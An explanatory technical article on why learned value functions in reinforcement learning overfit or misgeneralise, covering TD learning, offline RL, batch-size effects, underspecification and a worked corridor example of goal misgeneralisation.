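# Misgeneralisation and overfitting in learned value functions

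## What a value function is and how its data can shift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave from numerical rewards that follow its actions. Many of its methods rely on a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect in the long run from a given situation. Chess programs use one to judge a position, and some language model training pipelines use one to judge a half-finished answer. The agent nearly always has to learn its value function from limited experience, so the function can be wrong about situations outside that experience. Overfitting and misgeneralisation are two ways this can happen.

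### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The environment responds with a reward r and a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, π, which may be random. A run from a starting state to an end is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

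G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows its effect with a column of five cells. The agent moves up or down, the episode ends at either end of the column, and the only reward is 1 for entering the bottom cell. Call the three inner cells A, B and C, from the top. With γ = 0, only the move down from C has a nonzero value. With γ = 1, both moves from B are worth 1, because an agent that goes up can still come back down, so the values can't be used to choose between them. With γ = 0.9, going down from B is worth 0.9, and going up, which takes two extra steps, is worth 0.729.

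Those figures are values. The state-value function gives the expected return from a state when the agent follows π:

Vπ(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

The Q-function fixes the first action as well and follows π from then on:

Qπ(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

E stands for the average over the randomness in the environment and the policy. The advantage of an action a in state s is Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s). For a policy that always moves down, the advantage of going up from B is 0.729 − 0.9, or −0.171.

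Reward is what the environment gives the agent at one step, and value is a forecast of the discounted total reward. Cell A gives no reward whichever way the agent moves, yet its value under the always-down policy is 0.81. Value also depends on the agent's later choices. Under a policy that moves up or down at random, B's value is only about 0.38, although the rewards in the column are unchanged.

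### Two ways to fit a value function

The return from now on is the present reward plus the discounted return from the next step. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation:

Qπ(s, a) = E[ r + γQπ(s′, a′) ]

Here a′ is the action that π picks in s′. For the best possible policy, the equation instead takes a maximum over a′. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) notes that the true value function is the only function that satisfies the equation at every state and action. If the environment's probabilities are known and the states are few enough to list in a table, repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to it. Each full pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 22 passes cut it to a tenth or less.

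Practical problems rarely allow this. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and in a physical setting such as a kitchen the transition probabilities are unknown. Engineers instead work from sampled experience and replace the table with a function that has adjustable weights, now usually a neural network. A table update changes only one entry, but a network uses the same weights for every state, so an update at one state also changes the estimates at others, including states the agent has never visited. All the generalisation in a learned value function, good and bad, comes from these shared weights.

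One way to fit the function is regression on observed returns, also called Monte Carlo estimation. The policy runs to the end of the episode, and the estimate for each visited state moves towards the return that actually followed. Suppose the current estimate for B is 0.5 and the agent walks down from B through C to the goal. The observed return is 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate covers a tenth of the distance:

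V(B) ← 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.54

Bootstrapping does not wait for the end. After a single step it builds a target from the reward just seen and the function's own estimate for the next state, r + γV(s′), and moves the old estimate towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The learning rate is η, and the bracket is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. If the current estimate for C is 0.8, the target for B is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the TD error is 0.22, and

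V(B) ← 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522

The step is smaller than before because the estimate for C is below its true value of 1. Once later updates raise that estimate, the target for B will rise too. The Bellman error is the average TD error at a given state and action. It differs from the value error, which is the distance between the estimate and the true value (0.4 for B before the update).

Observed returns vary a good deal from run to run because they add up many random rewards, and they require episodes that end. Bootstrapping learns from every transition and is often far more efficient, but Murphy warns that it can diverge when the function is nonlinear, since the target changes with the weights. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, describe the common way to stabilise it. A replay buffer stores past transitions, and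 a delayed copy of the network supplies the targets. The two methods can also be blended using a parameter λ, where 0 gives one-step bootstrapping and 1 gives the full observed return.

The source of the target matters most for the study of errors. An observed return, however noisy, comes from the policy acting in the environment, whereas a bootstrapped target comes partly from the value function's own output, so mistakes in that output become part of the training data.

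### Actors, critics and reward models

Some agents have no separate policy. A Q-learning agent, for example, takes the action with the highest Q-value. Actor-critic methods learn both a policy, called the actor, and a value function, called the critic. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the training cycle. The actor generates experience, and the algorithm fits the critic to it. The algorithm then uses the critic's estimates to compute an advantage for each action, which determines whether that action becomes more or less probable. The critic never picks an action, but its errors affect the actor through those advantages.

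Language-model training adds a reward model, which people often mistake for a critic. A reward model takes a prompt and a complete answer and produces one score, usually after training on human preferences. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. The reward model stays frozen while the policy trains, so that the objective does not change. The critic takes a prompt and an unfinished answer and predicts the return that the current policy will earn from that point. Because the policy keeps changing, the algorithm refits the critic after every batch by regression on that batch's returns. Where a pipeline has both, the critic in effect predicts the reward model's score.

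*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that an imperfect critic is relatively safe because its value estimates act as a baseline and leave the objective unchanged on average, whereas a policy can learn to exploit a flawed reward signal. This is true if the algorithm only subtracts the critic's estimates from observed returns. If the critic also supplies bootstrapped targets, its errors can bias the update.

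Treating a reward model and a value function as interchangeable has caused problems in practice. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) examined proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on tasks that need long written reasoning. The critic was usually initialised as a copy of the reward model. But the reward model had been trained only to score finished answers, so using it as a critic meant applying it to partial answers that its training never covered. The less of an answer there was, the lower its output. This biased the advantages and pushed the policy towards short answers. The remedy was to hold the policy fixed, sample answers from it and train the critic to convergence before the main run. *VAPO* (2025) adopted the same step, fitting its critic to full observed returns.

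Many current systems avoid the problem by having no critic. Besta and colleagues report that recent reasoning models are often trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. They attribute this largely to the fact that dropping the critic saves memory and simplifies training at scale.

### Held-out data and what it assumes

Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", which is splitting the data. Researchers fit the weights on the training set, then use the validation set to choose between versions of the model and to decide when to stop training. Choosing this way makes the validation score a somewhat less reliable estimate of performance, because the best of a hundred candidates owes part of its score to luck. Careful researchers therefore keep a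 separate test set for a final estimate.

The procedure assumes that every example in all three sets comes independently from one distribution. If so, the average error on n held-out examples is a fair estimate of the error on new data from that distribution, and the estimate's typical deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It may not be a fair estimate of the error on data from a different distribution.

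For value functions, the examples are returns or transitions. Li and colleagues, for instance, set some transitions aside and measured the TD error on them. The independence of such examples is doubtful because neighbouring transitions in an episode resemble each other. A random split can leave near-copies on both sides, so it is safer to hold out whole episodes. The assumption of a single distribution is even more doubtful. Levine and colleagues point out that offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log and cannot gather more data, aims to produce a policy that acts differently from the behaviour in the log. The training distribution, from which the training inputs came, then differs from the deployment distribution, from which the inputs in use come. Any such difference is a distribution shift. How much harm it does depends on coverage, which is how much probability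 the training distribution gives to the inputs that matter in use.

### Three sources of shift

The environment may change. If the floor of a warehouse is wet, a robot can make a familiar move from a familiar position and get a different result, so the old value is wrong. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that classical work trained and tested agents in identical environments, which hides this problem. Other benchmarks test agents in new environments, drawn either from the training distribution or from a different one. Only the last design involves a shift in the sense used here, because new levels from the same level generator still come from the training distribution.

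Even in a fixed environment, a policy visits new states as it improves. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) gives an example from simulated locomotion, where an offline algorithm can train an agent to run using only a log of random movements. Once that agent acts for itself, it reaches state-action pairs that the log did not contain, and the Q-values there can be very inaccurate. The better the agent has learned, the further it moves from its data. The problem is worse when the log comes from a single policy.

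Levine and colleagues cite a result on imitation that indicates the scale of the problem. Suppose a policy learns from correct action labels and errs at a rate ε on the logged states. Over H steps, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If it can also get labels for the states it visits itself, the bound grows only as Hε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 1, up to a constant factor. The first guarantees nothing, since a policy can't make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps. The theorem concerns policies, but the same mechanism applies to value functions, because one error leads to an unfamiliar state, where the measured error rate no longer applies.

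The remaining shift comes from untried actions and can occur without any new states. A hospital's records show how patients fared under the treatments their doctors chose, but not how they would have fared under treatments no doctor tried. A bootstrapped target includes the Q-value of whatever action the current policy prefers in the next state, even if the log has no example of that action. Suppose a log of the five-cell column contains only downward moves from C, and the network happens to assign 3 to the untried move up. The maximum Q-value at C is then 3, so the target for going down from B becomes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, although no return in this environment can exceed 1. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the outcome as gross overestimation, followed by policies that exploit value that does not exist. An agent that could still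 experiment would try the move and correct its estimate, but an agent limited to a fixed log cannot.

This makes unfamiliar actions a problem during training. In offline learning, unfamiliar states do damage only later, when the policy acts, because the training targets never involve a state from outside the log, according to *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The damage can also look like overfitting. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which an actor-critic agent, trained offline on a simulated running task, first improved and then got sharply worse as training went on. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the decline, however, and the researchers conclude that it had a different cause.

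A value function overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training sample, so its error is higher on new data from the same distribution than on the sample itself. The difference between these errors is called the generalisation gap. A value function misgeneralises when it fits the training distribution well, including new data drawn from it, but is wrong on inputs that the distribution rarely or never produces. This can happen because many functions can fit the same data equally well and differ elsewhere, which is known as underspecification.

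## Overfitting in value functions

The generalisation gap can be written as a formula. Suppose an algorithm fits a value function V to n observed returns, G₁ to Gₙ, which followed from states s₁ to sₙ. With squared differences as the measure of error, the gap is the expected error on fresh examples minus the training error:

gap = E[ (V(s) − G)² ] − (1/n) Σ (V(sᵢ) − Gᵢ)²

An estimate lies closer to the returns that produced it than to new ones, because each of those returns moved the estimate towards itself. In the five-cell column, if the agent starts at B and moves up or down at random, B's true value is about 0.38. The return from one run is 0 if the agent leaves at the top, 0.9 if it walks straight down, and something in between if it wanders before reaching the bottom. The variance of these returns, σ², is about 0.16. If a table stores the average of k runs, its expected training error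 is σ²(1 − 1/k) and its expected error on fresh runs is σ²(1 + 1/k), so the gap is 2σ²/k. After one run, the table stores that run's return, so the training error is 0, while the expected error on fresh runs is 0.32. After four runs, the errors are 0.12 and 0.20. After 100 runs, both are about 0.16, the variance of the returns, which no value function can remove.

More runs help only if they come from the same source. Runs under the always-down policy would all return 0.9, so adding them would pull the average away from 0.38.

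In a large problem the agent visits most states once or never, so a table would stay at k = 1. A network can do better because its shared weights pool evidence from similar states, but a network with enough weights can also reproduce every training return exactly. A standard result in statistical learning theory relates the gap to this flexibility. Suppose the algorithm chooses among K functions, fixed in advance, whose errors lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of them has a gap larger than

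√( ln(K/δ) / 2n )

With a million functions, 10,000 independent examples and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.029. Quadrupling the number of examples halves it. The result assumes that the targets do not depend on the function, so it does not cover bootstrapping.

### Measuring the gap when the targets move

With bootstrapping, researchers usually compare the TD error on training transitions with the TD error on held-out ones. Both errors depend on the value function's own estimates. Suppose the agent always moves down, the estimate for C is 0.8 and the estimate for B is 0.72. The target for B is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the TD error is 0 on every training and held-out copy of this transition, even though B's true value is 0.9. Training then corrects the estimate for C to 1. The target for B rises to 0.9 and the TD error becomes 0.18, although the estimate for B is still 0.72. Held-out TD error can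 therefore rise while the value function improves, and a low TD error does not guarantee accurate values.

Observed returns from fresh episodes avoid this problem. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared estimates of a policy's return with its true return during training. Estimates from training episodes could fail to match the true return, whereas estimates from separate validation episodes followed it closely, including when it dropped. However, fresh episodes require additional experience, and their average return measures the policy's performance rather than the value function's errors. To study those errors, researchers have instead held part of the training process fixed.

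### Sample size and network size

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) studied eight problems small enough to solve exactly, including grid mazes and a simplified pendulum. They could therefore calculate the expected Bellman error instead of estimating it from a sample.

To stop the targets moving, the researchers recorded the sequence of Q-functions from an ordinary training run. They then repeated each fitting step with the same targets but different amounts of data, so any difference in validation error had to come from the amount of data. More samples lowered the validation error and, in full training runs, also led to faster learning and a better final policy. Sampling from a replay buffer gave the lowest validation error. This is surprising because the researchers measured the error on the current policy's distribution, while the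 buffer held transitions from many older policies. They believe the buffer helps mainly by reducing overfitting and covering more of the state space.

With 32 new samples per iteration, too few gradient steps on the same data made learning slow, while too many sped it up at first but gave worse results later. The researchers also tried ideal early stopping, ending each fitting step at the point with the lowest true Bellman error or the highest true return. The improvement was modest, even though this method used figures that no practical algorithm has access to.

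Large networks did better than small ones, even though they have more room to fit noise, so overfitting was not the main problem. Even with exact targets for every state and action, which rule out overfitting, small networks often ended up far from the best Q-function they could represent. Fu and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping passes through a series of intermediate Q-functions, and the network has to represent all of them, not only the last. Using too small a network did more harm in these problems than overfitting, though overfitting was also harmful. When the researchers isolated moving targets and a shifting data distribution, neither caused serious instability.

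### Many updates on the same data

The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient steps an agent takes for each new transition. Raising it often makes agents perform worse, even though it should let them learn more from the same experience. Li and colleagues studied why this happens using the common soft actor-critic algorithm. They focused on fish-swim, a simulated swimming task where high ratios hurt performance most.

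Agents with a high ratio might have performed worse because they explored badly and collected poor data. To test this, the researchers logged the experience of a single well-performing agent and replayed it in its original order to new agents with different ratios. Performance still fell as the ratio rose, even though every new agent received the same data. The logged agent's changing behaviour might also have caused the decline, but the decline remained when the researchers shuffled the log before replaying it. Shuffling keeps the data distribution constant but not the bootstrapped targets, so this experiment rules out only changes in the data as the cause.

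Unfamiliar actions explained part of the failure. The researchers measured how far the Q-values of the policy's preferred actions exceeded those of the logged actions. This excess was associated with poor performance on some tasks, but on fish-swim it stayed about the same while performance fell.

The TD error on held-out transitions was a better guide. On fish-swim, higher ratios generally lowered the training TD error, except at the highest ratio, and raised the validation TD error. Li and colleagues then tested different measurements as ways to choose among ratios of 1, 3, 9 and 20. For each measurement, they took the agent with the lowest value and recorded its rank by actual return, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Choosing at random would give an average rank of 2.5.

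| Measurement | Average rank, fish-swim | Average rank, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Excess Q-value of the policy's actions | 2.278 | 1.819 |
| Bias of the Q-values | 2.224 | 1.697 |
| Training TD error | 2.436 | 1.701 |
| Validation TD error | 1.360 | 1.605 |

On fish-swim, training TD error was hardly better than chance, while validation TD error was much better. Validation TD error also performed best across all seven tasks, but it led training TD error by only 0.096, and each measure's score has a standard error of about 0.05. The evidence for a general rule is therefore much weaker than the fish-swim result alone suggests.

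Several standard regularisation methods, such as dropout, weight decay and periodic resets, also lowered the validation TD error, and agents with a lower error tended to perform better. Li and colleagues then used the error to choose among such methods during training. They caution that it "cannot be used to directly conclude the existence of overfitting", and they think unfamiliar actions may be one cause of the error.

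### Large batches and poor targets

Averaging each gradient step over a larger batch of transitions gives a less noisy estimate of how to reduce the training error. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Preston Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) varied the batch size from 4 to 4,096 and the width of the critic from 256 to 4,096 units. On a simulated humanoid crawling task, larger batches generally lowered the training TD error. In critics 256 or 512 units wide, however, the validation TD error levelled off or rose, an effect the researchers call TD-overfitting. Wider critics could use larger batches before this happened.

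In the narrow critics, training error fell while validation error rose. The widest critics had the lowest training and validation errors. Memorisation is the usual cause of a growing gap between the two errors, but it should be worst in the widest critics, which have the most capacity to store individual targets. Preston Fu and colleagues also point out that a critic rarely fits its targets fully, because the targets keep changing.

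Their explanation is that narrow critics produce poor targets. A narrow critic can't easily change its estimate for one state without disturbing its estimates for others, so fitting one batch closely shifts its estimates elsewhere, and those estimates become part of the next targets. Large batches make this worse because each step follows the current targets more exactly. The noise in small batches keeps the critic from fitting so closely to targets that may be wrong.

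They tested this with a second, passive critic, which learned to match the main critic's targets by ordinary regression but did not help produce them. If the difficulty lay in fitting the targets, a wide passive critic should have solved it, but when the main critic was 512 units wide, a passive critic of 2,048 units fitted the targets slightly better than a narrow one and its validation TD error remained high. When the main critic was 2,048 units wide, passive critics of 512 or 1,024 units matched the targets quite well, and their validation error fell during training. Some of the narrower passive critics underfitted, but this did much less harm than poor targets did. The researchers therefore distinguish TD-overfitting from memorisation, because a critic that has memorised nothing can still TD-overfit if its targets come from a narrow network.

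How much extra data training needs depends on how far the batch size is from the best one. Across the settings tested, batches 1.5 to 8 times the recommended size required 16 to 19% more data to reach the same performance. Copying a batch size from one network to another could create a larger mismatch, since at eight updates per transition the best batch size differed about 40-fold between the smallest and largest networks.

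In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) found that larger batches did not reliably improve ordinary TD learning on simulated robot tasks, and they cite overfitting to inaccurate targets as the likely reason. Their results also show how inaccurate the targets can become. In one maze, every reward is −1 or 0, so no true value can be above 0, but in 14 of 15 runs the average Q-value rose above 0 and went on to exceed 900.

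*An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) reports an even sharper failure in two TD-based methods, which had a success rate of zero on two maze tasks when the batch size alone was raised to 4,096. The paper's own method treats the Bellman equation as a set of constraints in an optimisation problem. With its settings unchanged, it did better at batch sizes of 2,048 to 8,192 than at 256 in every case but one, where it kept 92% of its success rate at 256. This suggests that the TD updates caused the failure, rather than large batches in themselves.

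Park (2026), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, argues instead that the policy changes quickly early in training, so a large batch fits the value function precisely to behaviour that is about to disappear. Park trained a Q-learning agent without a replay buffer on ten Atari games and concludes that a large fixed batch lowers performance at every network size. This conflicts with the finding that large networks tolerate large batches, but for the largest network, raising the batch size from 4,096 to 16,384 lowered the score in only six of the ten games and raised it in the other four. A batch that grew from 2,048 to 16,384 as the policy settled scored higher than the fixed batch of 4,096 in nine games.

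Park's schedule is good evidence that timing matters, but not that overfitting is the reason. In this algorithm, a larger batch also means fewer updates for the same amount of experience, which alone could slow early learning. Li and colleagues' shuffled log is also evidence that changing behaviour is not the complete explanation, at least for agents with a replay buffer.

### How bootstrapping discourages generalisation

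Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that bootstrapping pushes networks towards memorisation because of the order in which it corrects errors. Suppose γ = 0.9 and every estimate is too low by 1. The bootstrapped target is then too low by 0.9, so the TD error is only 0.1 and the correction is slow. If the estimates are instead alternately too high and too low by 1 from one state to the next, the target is wrong in the opposite direction from the estimate. This gives a TD error of magnitude 1.9, and the correction is 19 times faster. TD learning therefore fits sharp differences between successive states before it fits the overall level of the values.

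More generally, one can write the initial error as a sum of patterns over the states, namely the eigenvectors of the policy's transition matrix. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ, which is close to 1 if the pattern varies smoothly from a state to its successors and negative if it alternates. For a table and a fixed policy, the size of each pattern in the error after training time t is

e(t) = exp(−(1 − γλ)t) × e(0)

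With regression on observed returns, the factor is exp(−t) for every pattern, so smooth and jagged errors shrink at the same speed.

Neural networks normally learn smooth patterns first, which helps them generalise. Bootstrapping gives them targets that change sharply between similar states early in training, when the values contain little information about long-run rewards. Lyle and colleagues argue that the network then learns to represent states separately.

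They measured this separation by applying a training step for one transition at a time and recording how it changed the estimates at other states. They arranged the changes in a matrix and calculated its approximate rank. A table has full rank because each update changes only one entry, while a function with a single weight has rank one because every update changes all the estimates in the same pattern. On Atari games with frequent rewards, the rank rose well above that of an untrained network, and the updates came to resemble those of a table. The rank stayed low without rewards, as the theory predicts. In another suite of games, a critic trained separately from its actor had a higher rank than the actors, at least early in training.

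Like the table at the start of this section, a high-rank network learns little about one state from returns in another, so it needs many more samples to reach the same gap. Lyle and colleagues also note that bootstrapping is more stable when updates spread less between states. Making a network generalise more during training could therefore make bootstrapping less stable.

They also trained new networks to copy finished agents. On Atari games, the copies chose their actions more consistently than the original agents when the researchers added noise to the input. This supports the account, since the copies learned from fixed outputs and never from early bootstrapped targets. But copying removes every kind of change in the targets, so the result does not show that the jagged early targets in particular were responsible.

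Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, compared fixed and bootstrapped targets on a chain of 15 states. They trained one critic that could change all its weights freely and another that learned only a low-rank adjustment to its random initial weights, which limits the ways the weights can change. The unrestricted critic was more accurate when the targets were the true values, but the restricted critic was more accurate when both learned by bootstrapping from 500 transitions of a random policy. The tightest restriction worked best with bootstrapping.

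The restriction helped only in the bootstrapped case, which is consistent with the view that an unrestricted critic follows its own bad targets too closely. But the two conditions also differed in their data, since the regression on true values covered every state and action evenly. The result doesn't contradict the advantage of wide critics, because the restricted critic still uses the whole network to compute its estimates.

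Zhuang and colleagues measured TD error on held-out transitions in larger robot tasks. In a task with a running dog, the restricted critic had both the lowest held-out error and the highest average return. In a humanoid walking task, it again had the highest return, but not the lowest held-out error. As in Li and colleagues' seven-task comparison, held-out TD error was a useful but imperfect indicator of return.

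*WCM* (2026) reports that, for robots that act on camera images and written instructions, performance in unfamiliar conditions first improved during training and then declined. The researchers also tried replacing the critic's estimates with a constant 0. Compared at similar performance in familiar conditions, the robots did better in unfamiliar ones with the constant than with the critic. The researchers suggest that the critic had overfitted, which may be right, but misgeneralisation could have caused the same decline even in a critic with no generalisation gap.

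## Misgeneralisation and why the data do not single out the right function

A value function with no generalisation gap can still be badly wrong in situations that its training distribution never produces, because the gap is the difference between the error on the training data and the expected error on that same distribution, and neither includes those situations.

Take a corridor with cells 0 to 10 and a wall at cell 10. During training, a coin always lies in cell 10, against the wall. The agent starts in a random cell, walks straight to the coin and picks it up on the step after it arrives, which ends the episode. The coin pays 0 or 20 with equal chance, so it pays 10 on average. With γ = 0.9, a coin d cells away is worth

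V = 10 × 0.9ᵈ

A network that sees a picture of the corridor could fit the training returns equally well by using the distance to the coin or the distance to the wall, because the two are equal in every training episode. If someone then moves the coin to cell 3, the two functions give different values. The corridor is a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game that Langosco, Koch and colleagues used to study agents that learn the wrong goal (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

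To put this formally, let P be the training distribution, Q the deployment distribution, and f and g two value functions such that

P( f(s) = g(s) ) = 1 and Q( f(s) = g(s) ) < 1

The functions f and g agree wherever P assigns positive probability and differ somewhere that Q does. If f gives the true values under both distributions and training returns g, then g misgeneralises. In the corridor, f uses the distance to the coin and g uses the distance to the wall. Real networks rarely agree exactly, so in practice f and g need only have nearly the same error on P.

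*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a looser condition, under which misgeneralisation can occur when two settings of a network's weights both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. This also covers overfitting, since a function that has memorised the training sample does well on it too. Requiring agreement on the whole training distribution, including examples not yet sampled, distinguishes misgeneralisation from overfitting.

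D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict between training and deployment. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information missing from the image, so the most accurate function on the training distribution has to use them, and it will fail on unmarked skin. The data therefore favour the wrong function, whereas in the corridor they favour neither the right function nor the wrong one. The learned function misgeneralises in both cases, because it fits the training distribution but gives wrong outputs outside it, but more data affects the two cases differently.

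### How inductive bias settles the choice

When several functions predict the training returns equally well, the returns don't determine which one is learned. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to produce some functions rather than others, and on chance. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could alter how a network behaved outside its training distribution.

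A network's architecture can rule out a function. A network that receives only the agent's cell number can't compute the distance to the coin, so with enough data it will learn the distance to the wall. Architecture also lets more settings of the weights produce some functions than others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that in wide feedforward networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute take up disproportionately large regions of the space of weights. Training that starts from random weights is presumably more likely to end in one of those regions.

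*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys many explanations of why large networks generalise at all and finds that they all rely on such a preference for simpler models among the many that fit the data perfectly. But what counts as simple depends on the network. The survey describes an argument that the preference comes from ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and that the preference suits image classification much better than tabular data. In the corridor, the wall never moves, so a network can compute the distance to the wall from the agent's position alone, while the distance to the coin also requires the coin's position. This is a reason to expect a network to learn the wall function, though one built to detect coins might well learn the coin function.

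The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects which function a network learns. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to separate two classes of points, one forming a single cluster and the other forming two. A straight line based on the first coordinate separates the classes fairly well, but a bent boundary that also uses the second coordinate does better. Gradient descent learned the straight line, and the optimiser Adam learned the bent boundary. The researchers proved this for a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, so weights with small gradients move as far as weights with large ones. The proof assumes an infinite sample, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference.

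Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent on six benchmark datasets with misleading features. Vasudeva and colleagues don't conclude that Adam is always preferable, and *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) gives one reason for caution. In one of their tests, the first piece of the intended rule was informative on its own, which gave the network an easy place to start. Some rules have no such piece. The theoretical example also differs from the corridor, because the bent boundary in the theoretical example has a lower error on the training distribution. But if gradient descent can miss a function that fits the training distribution better, there is little reason to trust it to find the intended function when others fit equally well.

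Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, measured how the choice of optimiser affected forecasts of share price volatility. They trained networks from the same initial weights on the same batches and changed only the optimiser. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this shifted the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times further than repeated runs with a single optimiser did. Yet the typical size of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7%, so held-out error would barely have distinguished the models.

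A proxy is a feature or goal that goes with the intended one in training. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or denser, meaning that it gives feedback more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for reproductive success but left them caring more about food and love than about their number of descendants. People eat every day but have children a few times at most. Similarly, when a value function is trained, a feature that accompanies reward at many steps gives more occasions to adjust the weights than one that matters once per episode. This expectation is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and we can't use it to predict which of several proxies a given network will learn.

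### Splitting the error in deployment

Let R̂ be a function's average squared error on its training sample, and let R_P and R_Q be its expected squared errors under the training and deployment distributions. Then

R_Q = R̂ + (R_P − R̂) + (R_Q − R_P)

The deployment error is the sum of the training error, the generalisation gap, and the change in error from the training distribution to the deployment distribution. Overfitting adds to the generalisation gap, and misgeneralisation adds to the change in error between distributions.

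Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, used a similar split to explain why image classifiers lost accuracy on new test sets. They built new test sets for two well-known benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing models lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on one and 11 to 14 on the other, and sampling error could account for only about one point. Recht and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a difference between the distributions, with slightly harder images in the new sets. Researchers had tuned models against the old test sets for years, but if overfitting to those sets had caused the loss, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have lost the most. They generally lost less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

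At cell 9 of the corridor, with the coin in cell 10, the return is either 0 or 20 × 0.9 = 18, with a mean of 9 and a variance of 81. A table that has stored the return from a single run has a training error of 0. A fresh return matches the stored one half the time and differs from it by 18 otherwise, so the table's expected squared error on fresh returns is 18² / 2 = 162, and its generalisation gap is also 162. The coin function and the wall function both give 9, and both have an expected squared error of 81, the lowest any function can reach. Testing on fresh returns from the training distribution therefore reveals the table's error but can't distinguish the coin function from the wall function.

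Now move the coin to cell 3 and put the agent in cell 4. The coin is again one cell away, so the true value is still 9. The wall is six cells away, so the wall function gives 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31. Its expected squared error is

81 + (9 − 5.31)² ≈ 95

This is far below the table's 162 and only 14 above the minimum. But the wall function gives 5.90 for cell 5 and 4.78 for cell 3. An agent that moves to the neighbouring cell with the higher estimate will walk away from the coin, reach the wall and earn nothing.

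Even the direction of the change in error can mislead. The table below gives the expected squared errors of both functions in four situations. The coin function is always correct, so its error comes entirely from the randomness of the payment.

| Situation | Coin function | Wall function | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at 4, coin at 10 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 0 |
| Agent at 4, coin at 3 | 81.0 | 94.6 | 13.6 |
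| Agent at 9, coin at 10 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 0 |
| Agent at 9, coin at 3 | 28.2 | 41.8 | 13.6 |

With the agent at cell 4, moving the coin nearly triples the coin function's error, although the function is right before and after the move. A nearby reward is discounted less, so its randomness affects the return more. With the agent at cell 9, moving the coin makes the wall function wrong but nearly halves its error, from 81 to 41.8. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021) reports that, on images of handwritten digits, shifting the test distribution raised the error in some cases and lowered it below the training distribution's error in others.

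Subtracting the lowest achievable error on each distribution fixes this, leaving the 13.6 in both cases. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, call the remainder regret and show that using it can change which estimate looks better. Suppose one source of data always produces 0.1, another produces 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a single estimate, either 0.3 or 0.6, must be used for both. The larger of the two expected squared errors is 0.29 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6, so 0.6 looks better. But most of that error is noise in the second source. After subtracting the better estimate's error on each source, the worst regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6.

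Agarwal and Zhang measure regret against the best function in the class, so low regret can hide a failure that all the candidates share. They also point out that offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem with the Bellman error, because squared TD errors include the randomness of the next state. Some methods subtract an estimate of that randomness. In a simulator, it is often easier to estimate the chosen policy's true value directly by restarting many episodes from one state and averaging the returns.

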